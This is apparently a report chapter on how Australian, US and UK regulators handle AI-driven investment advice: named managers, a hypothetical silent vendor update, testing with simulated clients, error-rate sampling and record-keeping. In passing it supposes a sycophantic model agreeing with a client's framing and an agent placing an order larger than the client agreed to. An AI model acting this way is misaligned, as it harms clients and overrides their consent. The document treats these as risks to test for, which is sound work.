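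States test individual representatives, usually with the Series 65 exam. At a federally registered firm, however, the SEC's definition of a representative excludes staff who do not regularly solicit, meet or otherwise communicate with clients. If clients deal only with an app, the firm may have nobody a state can test.

A federal exemption makes this arrangement available to small firms. Advisers with little money under management normally register with the states, which would be awkward for a new robo-adviser with a handful of clients in each of forty states. Since 2002, the internet adviser exemption has let such a firm register with the SEC instead if it advises clients through an interactive website. Originally, the firm could also advise fewer than fifteen clients outside the website in any twelve months.

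The SEC tightened the exemption in March 2024, after finding firms that relied on it without a working website. A firm must now have an operational website or app the whole time it relies on the exemption, and must use that site or app to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis. It must also give all its advice that way, whereas before it could advise fewer than fifteen clients by other means. Software must generate the advice from personal information that each client supplies.

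The amendment removed sham internet advisers, but it also gives a small firm that relies on this exemption a reason to keep humans out of the advice. If an employee notices a poor recommendation and telephones the client with a better one, the client benefits, but the firm has now given advice outside its website and may have lost its ground for federal registration. Australia, by contrast, requires a trained human somewhere in the firm.

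### The United Kingdom: a manager who answers personally

Since the end of 2012, retail investment advisers in the UK have needed a Level 4 qualification, roughly the standard of the first year of a degree. Firms must also be satisfied that their advisers are fit for the job. These rules apply to people who give advice, and a fully automated service may employ few or none. The more important protection is the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for how a firm runs its business.

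The firm divides its main areas of business among its senior managers and applies to the FCA for approval of each manager. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each manager is accountable for. As Mills explains, managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their areas. A breach by the firm is not enough to make a manager liable. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must also show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

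Many managers may share responsibility for a firm's AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that any of them could avoid that responsibility by blaming whoever runs IT or risk. For example, the head of a pensions business that uses a chatbot would have to take reasonable steps over its use there.

| Country | Named human | Competence required | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible manager | At least one must meet the standard for human advisers | The role shows that the firm is competent; the firm answers for the advice |
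| United States | Chief compliance officer | Knowledge of the Advisers Act, with no examination | Administering the firm's compliance policies |
| United Kingdom | Senior manager | Fitness for the post, in the FCA's judgement; no general need for an adviser's qualification | Taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in a defined area |

Australia's regime of personal accountability for executives covers banks, insurers and pension trustees, but not ordinary advice firms.

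### A silent update

The differences matter most when the fault begins outside the firm. For example, a licensed firm might advise 200 new clients a week through a chat service, using a language model rented from a vendor. The model interviews each client and rates how much loss they can tolerate. The firm then uses its own table to match the rating to one of five portfolios.

The vendor replaces the model overnight with a new version under the same name and tells nobody. The new version is friendlier and interprets what clients say more literally. If the 58-year-old with the bond fund says she is bored with bonds and wants some excitement, it records a high tolerance for loss, where the old version would have treated the remark as a mood. The share of clients in the riskiest portfolio rises from 20% to 30%. By the time the firm notices, six weeks later, about 120 people hold a portfolio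 that the old version would not have given them.

The responsible person did not know about the update, but the firm had the figures on its own advice all along. With 200 clients a week, chance alone would rarely move the share put in the riskiest portfolio by more than about six percentage points, so a jump of ten points would have stood out in the first weekly count. A firm with only ten clients a week has a much better excuse, because the same change would mean one extra client a week in that portfolio, and it could take six weeks of figures to distinguish that from chance.

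The person who sees the evidence of a problem may also not be the one who understands it. An engineer might notice in the system's logs that the replies have become longer and warmer, and think this an improvement. A manager with an adviser's training would recognise the danger but never reads the logs. Because ASIC allows different people to hold the two kinds of knowledge, an Australian firm can satisfy the guide and still miss the problem unless those people talk to each other.

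Nobody at the firm could have stopped the vendor from releasing a new version, but the firm chose the vendor and could have looked for one that lets customers stay on a fixed version or promises notice of changes. It also let the model rate clients' tolerance for loss, when it could have used the model only for conversation and a fixed questionnaire for the rating. It could switch the service off at any time. Most of the manager's control therefore comes from purchasing and design decisions made months before anything goes wrong.

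The vendor's change started the harm, and it continued because nobody at the firm was checking the figures. With a check at the end of every week, about 20 clients would still have received the wrong portfolio, but the other 100 or so would not have. It would be fair to blame the manager for those 100 or so, even though the vendor acted first, but not for all 120.

In Australia, a licensee that outsources work remains responsible for the services its clients receive, and must choose its supplier carefully and monitor the supplier's performance (ASIC RG 255.67 to 255.69). In ASIC's example, a licensee pays "Company A" to build its whole platform, including the algorithm. The licensee still provides the advice and must make sure that the algorithm serves clients' best interests. Company A needs no licence because it does not advise the clients.

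A UK firm would also have to answer for the advice, and the FCA could ask what the senior manager had done to prevent or shorten the six weeks. In the United States, the SEC would probably examine the firm's written policies. The firm would struggle to defend chat-service policies that did not cover changes to the model. The chief compliance officer might have to explain that omission, but would not be liable for the 120 portfolios just for holding the post.

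### What counts as a reasonable step

The UK test suits this case best because it separates harm a careful manager could have prevented from other harm. Its weakness is that managers do not know in advance what the FCA will think reasonable. Mills (2026) raised this problem in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech given on 28 January, while the review was still gathering evidence. Regulators had built their frameworks for systems that updated occasionally and behaved predictably, with responsibility located inside the firm. Mills asked what reasonable steps look like when the model "updates weekly", contains components the firm does not directly control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives. The speech left the question open and invited views on how the existing rules might need to adapt.

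The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, had also just called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee wanted the guidance to cover the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts also wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings.

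The review received 140 written submissions, and Mills found that no firm argued for changing the senior manager model, although many were considering how to keep complying with it as they automate. This is weaker support for the model than it sounds, because the submissions came from firms and other organisations, while the personal risk falls on individuals, whose interests may differ from their employer's. Firms may also have preferred a familiar regime to new rules written for AI. Even so, a firm that thought the model unworkable could easily have said so in a submission.

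Mills expects the regime to work well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, though a consultant may have to challenge the output firmly. Oversight is harder when the human is only an approver, and the regime is seriously strained when the human is an observer. The manager is still formally accountable, but "meaningful human control" is likely to be difficult to demonstrate.

The manager in the example is closer to that last position than the firm might admit. The client can refuse the service's advice, but no employee sees a recommendation before the client does, so the firm's staff are already observers. Describing the chatbot as a mere assistant to the client doesn't mean the firm's own oversight is simple.

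The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives guidance through examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms, contact with the industry and testing programmes. A Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the guidance's three main subjects, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. Examples suit a test of reasonableness, because a manager who departs from good practice without a reason will find it harder to defend the decision. They are less useful in situations that nobody has yet faced.

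David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). It was already clear that firms using agentic AI keep their regulatory obligations, as do their senior managers, and the FCA repeated this on 24 November, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Managers still have to judge for themselves how often to check a model that changes every week, and be prepared to justify their decision.

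### Is the named manager a scapegoat?

Critics consider this unfair. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. A further objection is that a firm that wants to automate its advice needs a manager to accept responsibility for a model that the manager cannot inspect and whose updates the manager cannot veto. When the advice goes wrong, that manager is the only person the regulator can punish, and the vendor that caused the problem faces no consequences.

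According to HCR Law, the FCA says it is reasonable to expect understanding from a senior manager. This is only a partial answer, because nobody fully understands a large language model, and no honest person could accept the post if full understanding were required. Understanding the risks and the controls, as in ASIC's "general understanding", is a demanding standard but a possible one. The manager in the example needed only a count of how many clients were getting each portfolio, not an explanation of why the new model accepted what the 58-year-old said.

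The legal test is a better reason to think the manager is not a scapegoat. A scapegoat is usually chosen by somebody else afterwards and blamed whatever they did, whereas a senior manager agrees to a written area of responsibility beforehand and is liable only for falling short of what a reasonable person in the post would have done. A manager who had insisted on notice of updates and a weekly count could quite easily mount a defence over the 20 unavoidable cases. This gives the manager a strong reason to insist on both before the service opens.

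Mills gives another reason for making individuals accountable as well as firms. A firm racing to adopt AI might accept penalties as a cost of growth, but the people who must approve that choice would find it less attractive if they were personally accountable. The argument is plausible, but the review contains no evidence that the regime has slowed any firm's use of AI.

This assumes that the manager has the power to refuse. An executive at a large bank can reject a vendor's terms or delay a launch. At a small firm, the owner may have already signed the contract and then asked a colleague to take responsibility for it. The scapegoat objection is much stronger at a small firm, and stronger still for agents that act without approval. Mills acknowledges that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the accountable person may be unable to exercise real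 control.

The regulator still has reason to name a responsible manager. An AI system has no legal personality in UK law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and without a named manager only the firm could be held responsible. If the manager cannot control the system, a better response is for the firm to delegate less to it, perhaps by keeping the risk rating in a fixed questionnaire. A manager who must answer for the system is the person most likely to argue for that change.

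### Vendors outside the licence

Firms could more easily take responsibility for the advice if vendors had to help them. In the example, one email about the update might have prevented most of the harm, but advice law didn't require the vendor to send it. The vendor owed the firm only what was in their contract.

Firms find it hard to supervise suppliers even without silent updates. The FCA spoke to around 140 financial firms during 2025, and MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that they had trouble assessing whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks. In its October guidance, the FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

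No firm can fully solve overreliance on its own. If fifty advice firms use the same provider's model, one update can distort the advice at all of them at once. Each firm sees only its own clients, and the smallest firms may have too few to notice the change. The FCA could then have to ask fifty managers whether they took reasonable steps over an update that none of them decided to make. Mills likewise says that individual firms may be unable to guard fully against outages and security breaches at a major provider.

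The UK Treasury can bring a vendor under direct oversight by designating it a "critical third party" if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and its supervisory arm then oversee the services the company provides to the sector. In January, the Treasury Committee criticised the slow progress in designating a major cloud and AI provider, Regulation Tomorrow reported.

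Designation would help with a model that half the industry uses, but its purpose is to protect the financial system. A vendor's update that puts 120 people in the wrong portfolio harms them without threatening that system. As Mills notes, designation also leaves each firm responsible for managing the effects of a supplier's failure on its own business. For most advice firms, the practical protection is therefore a contract that guarantees a fixed version of the model or notice before it changes, though a firm with ten new clients a week is not in a strong position to ask for either.

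## Testing the advice algorithm before and after release

A firm whose vendor gives no notice of updates can still test the service its clients use. The Australian, American and British regulators all want firms to test, but little of what they have published about it is binding, and the most detailed parts describe software that follows fixed rules.

### Australia: from design document to sampled advice

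ASIC gives the fullest instructions, in a list at RG 255.73 that covers a digital advice service from design to daily use. The list begins with documents setting out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, including any decision rules. For a fixed questionnaire with five portfolios, these might state that the service advises on retirement savings but not on debt, and that nobody who needs the money within three years gets the riskiest portfolio. If a tester finds a 64-year-old in that portfolio, they can use the documents to tell whether the program broke a rule or the firm had no rule for that case.

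The firm also needs a written test strategy, with plans, test cases, results and an account of how it fixed any defects. A test case pairs an input with an expected result. For example, the input might be a client who retires in two years and gives the boldest answer to every question about risk, and the expected result would be any portfolio except the riskiest. If the program returns the riskiest, the developer corrects the rule. The tester then reruns that case and all the earlier ones, because a fix can break something that used to work. ASIC expects robust testing before the first client receives advice, and regular testing afterwards.

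Firms should also control changes to the algorithm by preventing unauthorised access and being able to show what changed over the past seven years. They should review it when markets or the law change, because even an unmodified program can start giving wrong advice if Parliament alters the tax on pension withdrawals. They should also be able to suspend faulty advice, have enough people and technology to supervise the algorithm, and sign off internally that they have taken all these steps.

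Most of this testing shows whether the program follows its rules, but the rules themselves may be bad. ASIC therefore expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice that clients received (RG 255.74). The reviewer should use judgement and not just follow a checklist. Reviews should be frequent at first and closer after any change to the algorithm. It would also be prudent to run some test scenarios after a change. ASIC does not specify a sample size, but says the arrangements depend on the nature, scale and complexity of the advice.

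ASIC also expects a service with a limited scope to turn away clients whom it does not suit. If a client's answers contradict each other, the service should query them, have someone contact the client, or turn the client away. ASIC says it is more likely to scrutinise a service that ends up advising every client. A firm can easily measure the share of clients it turns away from the first day, and a share of zero is a warning sign.

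### The United States: suggestions, then inspections

The SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers on 23 February 2017, which the law firm Dechert summarised in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017). The staff suggested that firms test their code before adding it to the platform and periodically afterwards, check that it performs as they have told clients it will, and make sure that modifications do not harm client accounts. The staff also mentioned backtesting, or running an algorithm on past market data to see how its choices would have turned out.

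The staff were uneasy that some questionnaires gave clients no chance to add information or context, and that some firms did not follow up on answers or address contradictions between them. They suggested that firms disclose what the algorithm does, what it assumes, when the firm might override it, and how much humans oversee the accounts. Firms could also tell clients about code changes that might materially affect their portfolios.

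All of this was optional, as the SEC said at the time that robo-advisers owe clients the same fiduciary duties as other registered advisers but may meet them in various ways. The SEC later reported on its examinations of these firms in *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Nearly all the firms examined received a deficiency letter, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Most had inadequate compliance programmes, and some of their policies did not cover whether the algorithms were performing as intended. Many firms did not test whether the advice matched their clients' objectives.

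A deficiency letter does not mean that any client lost money, since the letters also covered matters such as advertising and privacy notices. The SEC chose a varied set of firms, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry. But the lack of testing is serious even without evidence of losses, because a firm that never tests its advice has no good way of knowing whether it is harming anyone.

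The examiners also found better practice. Some firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly and involved portfolio managers or compliance staff as well as the developers. Most restricted access to the code and told compliance staff in advance about substantive changes. Many firms that rented a platform reported that the provider notified them of changes, which the vendor in the silent update failed to do. Quarterly tests are reasonable for code that changes only when somebody edits it. If a vendor updates a language model every week, quarterly testing covers about one version in thirteen.

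### The United Kingdom: supervised trials and published examples

In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, selected firms try out AI applications with support from the regulator and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI systems. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms, and firms could apply to join the first between July and September 2025. According to the FCA, that group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and many of its AI applications concerned retail financial services.

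Eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, joined the second group and began testing in April 2026. One use being tested is AI-enabled targeted support for investments, a new UK category between information and full advice. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. That report could be the most useful British evidence yet on how to test such a service. However, only fourteen firms have taken part across the two groups (Scottish Widows was in both), and firms that apply for a trial are likely to be better prepared than those that don't.

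Firms that responded to the FCA's consultation on the scheme asked for more support with model evaluation, model validation and scenario testing, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Some also worried that they could not see enough of how other companies' models work.

The FCA's page of good and poor practice, published in October and updated on 1 December, is available to everyone outside the trials. Its examples come partly from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, another of the FCA's AI initiatives. In June, the FCA had said it would share practice on questions including how firms test models and monitor outcomes. The published guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). LawFuel expects closer supervision of how firms use AI.

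### What binds a firm

RG 255 uses "must" for legal duties, and "expect" and "should" for how ASIC thinks a firm would generally comply with them. The whole list on testing is in the second category. The underlying legal duty, to have adequate risk management systems, does not apply to most firms supervised by Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The American and British material has a similar division between legal duties and guidance on complying with them.

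| Regulator | Binding on the firm | Guidance only |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Adequate risk management systems; the duty to act in the client's best interests; keeping certain records | Design documents, test plans, control of changes and review of sampled advice |
| SEC | Fiduciary duty; written compliance policies with a yearly review | The 2017 suggestions on code, questionnaires and disclosure; the good practices noted in 2021 |
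| FCA | The Consumer Duty and other existing rules | The examples of good and poor practice; AI Live Testing is voluntary |

A firm can lawfully ignore the right-hand column if it meets its duties another way. ASIC invites firms with a different method to contact it, but warns that firms that don't meet its expectations are more likely to face an inquiry. The guidance probably matters most after something goes wrong. A firm that gave bad advice to hundreds of clients and had no test plan would struggle to argue that its risk management was adequate.

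Neither ASIC nor the SEC's staff set a maximum error rate, so each firm has to decide what rate of bad advice its tests should be able to rule out. This is much harder to decide for a language model than it was for a questionnaire.

### Why the old tests fall short

A computer can run every possible set of answers to a fixed questionnaire and check that no client who needs the money within three years gets the riskiest portfolio. If every case passes, the service will not break that rule for any client until someone changes the program.

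Testers cannot list everything a client might type to a language model. A 58-year-old might ask whether to sell her bond fund and mention in the same message that her husband has stopped working because he is ill. Testers also cannot compare the model's reply with a single correct one, because many replies would be acceptable. A good reply might ask how much income the household has lost before recommending anything.

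The answers also vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a sound reply one time and a poor one the next. Suppose the model tells the 58-year-old to put everything into one share fund in one run out of twenty. A tester who tries her question once has a 95% chance of missing the bad answer, and one who tries it ten times still has a 60% chance. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

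Small differences in wording can also matter. "Should I sell the bond fund?" and "I've decided to sell the bond fund, which is sensible, isn't it?" should get the same advice, because the client's finances are the same. A model that tends to agree with its user may approve of the sale only in the second case. A questionnaire largely avoids this problem because clients can only choose from answers that the firm wrote.

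Updates cause the most trouble for testers. When a developer edits a fixed rule, the tester knows which rule changed and can concentrate on the cases it affects. But a new version of a language model may behave differently in any conversation, including in ways the vendor did not intend or notice. Strictly speaking, all earlier test results then describe a product the firm no longer offers.

Much of ASIC's list still makes sense for a language model. A firm can write down which funds the model may recommend and which subjects it must refuse, keep a log of defects, and require a sign-off. It can also leave the risk rating and the choice of portfolio to fixed rules, so that those parts of the service stay fully testable. But the firm needs new kinds of test case for the parts it gives to the model, and it has to treat a pass as an estimate of how reliably the model will perform.

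### Simulated clients and paired cases

A simulated client can replace the fixed test case. The tester writes a client profile and a short note of what a suitable reply must and must not do. A second language model then plays the client and talks to the advice service. The firm can run thousands of these conversations overnight without putting anybody's savings at risk.

For example, the profile of the 58-year-old might include £180,000 in the bond fund, nine years to retirement and £9,000 of credit card debt that she mentions only if asked. To test the model's questions as well as its answers, the note might require the service to ask about her debts and how she would react to a large loss before it recommends anything.

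Simulated clients can easily be more cooperative than real ones. A language model playing a client may write clear sentences, answer what it is asked and stay on the subject, while real people contradict themselves and forget that they have a second pension. A firm can make the simulated clients more realistic by basing them on real conversations and complaints, with the names removed. Even then, the tests will cover only the situations that someone at the firm has seen or imagined.

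Paired cases are the most efficient way to use these clients. The tester writes two profiles that differ in a single fact and compares the advice. The advice should differ if one woman retires in nine years and the other in nine months, but not if one client is called Susan and the other Steven. The tester only needs to know whether the fact should make a difference, not which portfolio is best. However, a service that gives Susan and Steven the same bad advice will pass that comparison.

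Because the answers vary, the tester has to run each profile many times. Suppose that in 100 conversations each, the service puts Susan in the riskiest portfolio 22 times and Steven 31 times. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the service treated them identically. If the counts were 220 and 310 in 1,000 conversations each, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

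### Who grades the answers

A firm can identify unsuitable replies by grading its software as ASIC graded human advice in 2012, against benchmarks agreed with experts. Preferably, the graders should not know which version of the model produced the replies they are reading. The firm should also have two experts independently grade some of the same conversations. If they often disagree, the firm needs to clarify its benchmarks before relying on the results.

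Clients cannot test the quality of the advice, and their satisfaction scores mainly measure whether they liked the service. ASIC's shoppers often praised poor advice, and a fluent, friendly chatbot may well earn even more undeserved praise.

Expert grading is expensive. At twenty minutes per conversation, grading 300 conversations takes 100 hours and grading 30,000 takes 10,000 hours. A firm can instead have another language model grade most of the conversations and use experts to check its work. The experts should read a random selection of the conversations that the model passed as well as those that it failed, because the grading model may make the same mistakes as the model that gives the advice. If both models infer from a client's boredom with bonds that the client has a high tolerance for loss, the grading model will pass the advice that the firm most needs to catch.

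### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a service holds a million conversations a year, and experts review 300 of them and find no unsuitable advice. This sounds reassuring, but the true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that 300 randomly chosen conversations are all sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

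(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a firm checks a random sample of 300 conversations and finds no unsuitable advice, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all its conversations contain any. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound after a clean sample at roughly three divided by the sample size. In a million conversations, a 1% limit allows up to 10,000 with unsuitable advice. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the firm cannot tell from this sample.

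| Conversations reviewed, all sound | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Bad conversations still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound. With one unsuitable answer among the 300, it would be about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the firm draws its sample at random, with equal probability, from the conversations it wants to make a claim about. A sample of short conversations, or of ones that employees made up, does not support such a claim about real clients. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise all the unsuitable advice they see. If they miss one case in five, the bound after a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.25%.

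Even a random sample can miss a small group. Suppose one client in 200 mentions a serious illness, and the model ignores the illness every time. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including no such client, and the test would then miss a fault that affects 5,000 clients a year. The firm should therefore look for conversations that mention illness, debt or bereavement and sample them separately. If there are too few, it can use simulated clients, although the result then depends on how realistic they are.

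The problem is worse for small firms. The firm in the earlier example, with 200 new clients a week, would need a week and a half to collect 300 conversations, while a firm with ten would need thirty weeks. If the vendor updates the model weekly, the larger firm could read every conversation with that week's version, find no errors, and still be unable to rule out an error rate of 1.5%. If the smaller firm did the same, it could not rule out an error rate of 26%. It has to rely mainly on simulated clients, or pool its results with other firms that use the same model in much the same way.

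Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends partly on the alternative. ASIC judged 39% of its small sample of licensed human advice poor, so a service that met the same benchmarks 99% of the time would be a great improvement, and keeping it off the market until it was perfect would be a mistake. However, a single average rate counts a slightly expensive fund the same as an unsuitable transfer of a whole pension. A firm would do better to set separate limits for different harms before testing starts, and to spend most of its reviewing time on advice that clients could not undo.

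### Watching the service after release

Tests before release cannot cover situations that nobody has imagined or versions that do not exist yet. A weekly count of portfolios would have caught the silent update in the earlier example, but only after some clients had received the wrong portfolio. A firm can catch such an update sooner by running the same set of simulated clients through the algorithm every morning before the service opens.

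Suppose the set contains 500 clients. The old version puts 100 of them in the riskiest portfolio, and on the morning after the update the new version puts 150 there. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 20, so the firm could send that day's clients to a fixed questionnaire while it looked into the change, and perhaps none of them would get the wrong portfolio. The test works only if the set includes people who talk as the 58-year-old did about being bored and wanting some excitement. If all 500 describe their attitude to risk in neat, literal sentences, the new version may treat them exactly as the old one did.

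The morning test also helps firms follow ASIC's advice to carry out closer reviews after a change to the algorithm. A firm that rents its model may not know when the model has changed, but if the test results shift unexpectedly, it would know to have experts read more of the real conversations.

Complaints are a poor substitute for testing because they arrive too late. By the time a client discovers that a pension plan was bad, the firm may have replaced the model hundreds of times. But the firm can notice within days if clients suddenly start telling the service that it has misunderstood them, or if the service stops turning anyone away.

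Agents need a further check because they act as well as talk. An agent might tell the 58-year-old that it will move a tenth of her savings into shares, then place an order that invests all of it. A grader who read only the conversation would pass the agent. The tester has to give the agent a simulated account, let it place orders there, and compare the final balance with what the client agreed to.

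## Records that let an answer be reconstructed

Tests estimate how often a service gives bad advice, but settling a client's complaint fairly requires a record of the particular advice, which may be years old. Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have binding rules on which records advisers must keep. These rules apply to advice from software as well as from people, but they are easier to meet with a fixed questionnaire than with a language model.

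### What firms must keep, and for how long

In Australia, section 912G of the Corporations Act requires a licensee to keep records showing that its personal advice to retail clients met the best interests duty. ASIC's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) lists what the records must contain: the information the provider relied on, the action it took, the advice itself, and the reasons for thinking the advice was appropriate. If there was a conflict of interest, the licensee also needs evidence that it put the client first. The records must stay accessible for seven years from the day of the advice, even if the licensee gives up its licence. Most of these duties do not apply to advice that does not need a Statement of Advice. Section 912G expires on 1 October 2029 unless ASIC renews it, as it did in 2024.

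ASIC expects a firm's records of changes to its algorithm to go back seven years as well. If the firm stores the old versions, as ASIC suggests, a reviewer can match an old recommendation to the version that produced it.

The SEC's Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep many kinds of record, from ledgers and bank statements to compliance policies. Written communications are usually the most useful to a client with a complaint. Under eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, these include everything in writing that a firm sends or receives about a recommendation or advice, so both sides of a client's chat with a robo-adviser are covered. The firm must keep them for five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry, the first two years in its own office. It may store them electronically if it indexes them, keeps a duplicate and guards against alteration.

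Under the American rule, a firm generally does not have to record why its advice suited the client. It must, however, record its reasons if it recommends a particular security to ten or more people without explaining why, so a newsletter may require a record of reasons when a personal reply does not. For each order, the firm must also identify the person connected with the firm who recommended the trade, but the rule does not specify whom to name if a program made the recommendation.

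British retention periods depend on the product. The FCA's *COBS 9.5 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records* requires a firm to keep its suitability records indefinitely for a pension transfer, such as giving up a salary-linked company pension, for five years for a personal pension, and for three years in most other cases. The firm need not keep them if the client does not proceed. That exemption makes little sense for a language model, because bad advice that a client turns down still reveals a fault that may affect the next client.

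A different chapter covers business under MiFID, a set of investment rules inherited from the European Union that applies to much of the UK's advice on shares and funds. The FCA's *COBS 9A.4 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records* requires the firm to record when it advised a retail client, what it recommended, and the suitability report it provided. The FCA's *SYSC 9.1 General rules on record-keeping* requires firms to keep these records for at least five years. It also requires that the FCA be able to "reconstitute each key stage of the processing of each transaction", and that any correction leave the original visible.

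| Regulator | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Evidence that personal advice met the best interests duty | Seven years from the advice |
| ASIC (expected, not binding) | Changes to the algorithm | The past seven years |
| SEC | Written communications about advice | Five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
| FCA | Suitability records for pension transfers | Indefinitely |
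| FCA | Suitability records for personal pensions and life policies outside MiFID | Five years |
| FCA | Most other suitability records outside MiFID | Three years |
| FCA | Records of MiFID business | Five years |

Targeted support, the new British service that makes one suggestion to a whole group, has a looser record-keeping standard. The FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* requires firms to keep enough records for the regulator to check the design and delivery of the service. In practice, a firm would need to keep the definition of the group, the reasons for the suggestion, and evidence that the client belonged to the group.

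### Replay, explanation and justification

A good record may let a firm replay an answer by running the same inputs again and getting the same result. It may also let the firm explain the answer by showing how the system got from the inputs to the recommendation, or justify it by showing that the recommendation suited the client on the facts available at the time. People often treat these as the same thing when they ask for AI advice to be "auditable", but a firm can do one without being able to do the others.

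With a fixed questionnaire, a firm can reproduce, explain and justify its advice. Suppose a client's ten answers add up to 34 points, and the table puts scores from 30 to 36 in portfolio four. Anyone with the answers and the right version of the table can repeat the sum and get the same result. The sum also explains why the client was given that portfolio. It doesn't justify the choice, because a bad table would produce the same bad advice every time. For that, the firm needs a further argument that portfolio four suits people who score 34, and it can write that argument once for the whole table.

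A language model's reply is hard to reproduce even while the model is still in service. A firm can often turn off the deliberate randomness in how the model chooses words, but the reply may still vary. The vendor's computers process many users' requests together, and the way they group requests can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. One different word early on can change the rest of the reply. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep a copy and control these conditions, but a firm that rents a model usually cannot, and it can no longer run the model once the vendor withdraws it.

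Explaining a recommendation is harder still, because nobody can reliably trace it through a large model's billions of numbers as an inspector traces a score through a table. The firm can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is more generated text and may omit the deciding factor. The notes some models write before answering have the same weakness.

An experiment is more trustworthy. The firm can delete one fact and rerun the conversation many times. If the model recommends shares in 18 of 20 runs when the client says she is bored with bonds, and in 3 of 20 when she doesn't, the remark clearly affected the recommendation. This is often all the explanation a manager needs, but the experiment requires a working copy of the model.

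An expert can judge whether an answer was justified without access to the model, by checking whether the advice suited the client's circumstances, as ASIC's graders did with human advice in 2012. Nobody can rerun a meeting with a human adviser, and an adviser's later account of their reasoning may be sincere but wrong. The Australian and British rules on advice records are therefore mostly about justification, and a language model can in principle meet them.

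A model can write a fluent suitability report for almost any recommendation, so a model-drafted report is weak evidence until somebody checks it against what the client wrote. Australian law also requires a record of the information the provider "relied on". A firm can show that the model received information about the client's debts, but it may be unable to show that this information affected the answer.

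### The minimum record for a language model

The table below lists the records a firm would need to keep about each conversation, using the example of the 58-year-old who asks whether to sell her bond fund. Standing instructions are the text a firm gives the model before every conversation. Tool calls are the model's requests to other programs.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
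| Client facts | Aged 58, £180,000 in a bond fund, retiring in nine years | Whether the advice fitted what the firm already knew |
| Prompt | Her messages, word for word | What she asked, and what she mentioned in passing |
| Standing instructions | "Ask about household income before recommending anything" | Whether the firm had told the model to do the right thing |
| Model version | The vendor's dated identifier, with the settings in use | Which other clients dealt with the same model |
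| Retrieved documents | The share fund's factsheet as it stood that day | Whether the model had correct facts |
| Tool calls | A request to the risk-rating program, and the rating it returned | Whether the fault lay in another program |
| Answer | The whole reply, with any warnings | What the service told her |
| Action | The order, its time and the resulting balance | Whether the trade matched what she had agreed to |

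No regulator prescribes this list, and the law requires some parts of it more clearly than others. In the United States, the client's messages and the replies clearly count as written communications about advice, but it is less clear that the standing instructions and the model version do. Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, argues in Law360 (2026) that advisers must keep an AI output whenever they would have to keep the same document from a human. He says they "may wish" to keep earlier drafts, prompts and referenced documents as well, and more of them where the use is riskier. That seems too weak for a service that advises the public with no human in between, because without the instructions and the version, a firm can read the bad advice but has little chance of finding out who else received it.

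The model version is the easiest item to get wrong. In the silent update described earlier, the vendor changed the model but kept its name, so a log of names would not have shown the change. If the firm also keeps the results of its daily test on simulated clients, it may be able to date such a change even if the vendor never admits to one.

### A complaint three years later

Suppose the 58-year-old wrote that she was bored with bonds, and added that her husband had stopped working because he was ill. The service recommended moving all £180,000 of her pension into the share fund, she agreed, and it placed the order. Three years later the fund has fallen by 30%, leaving her with £126,000. She complains that the service ignored her husband's illness, but the vendor retired the model eighteen months ago.

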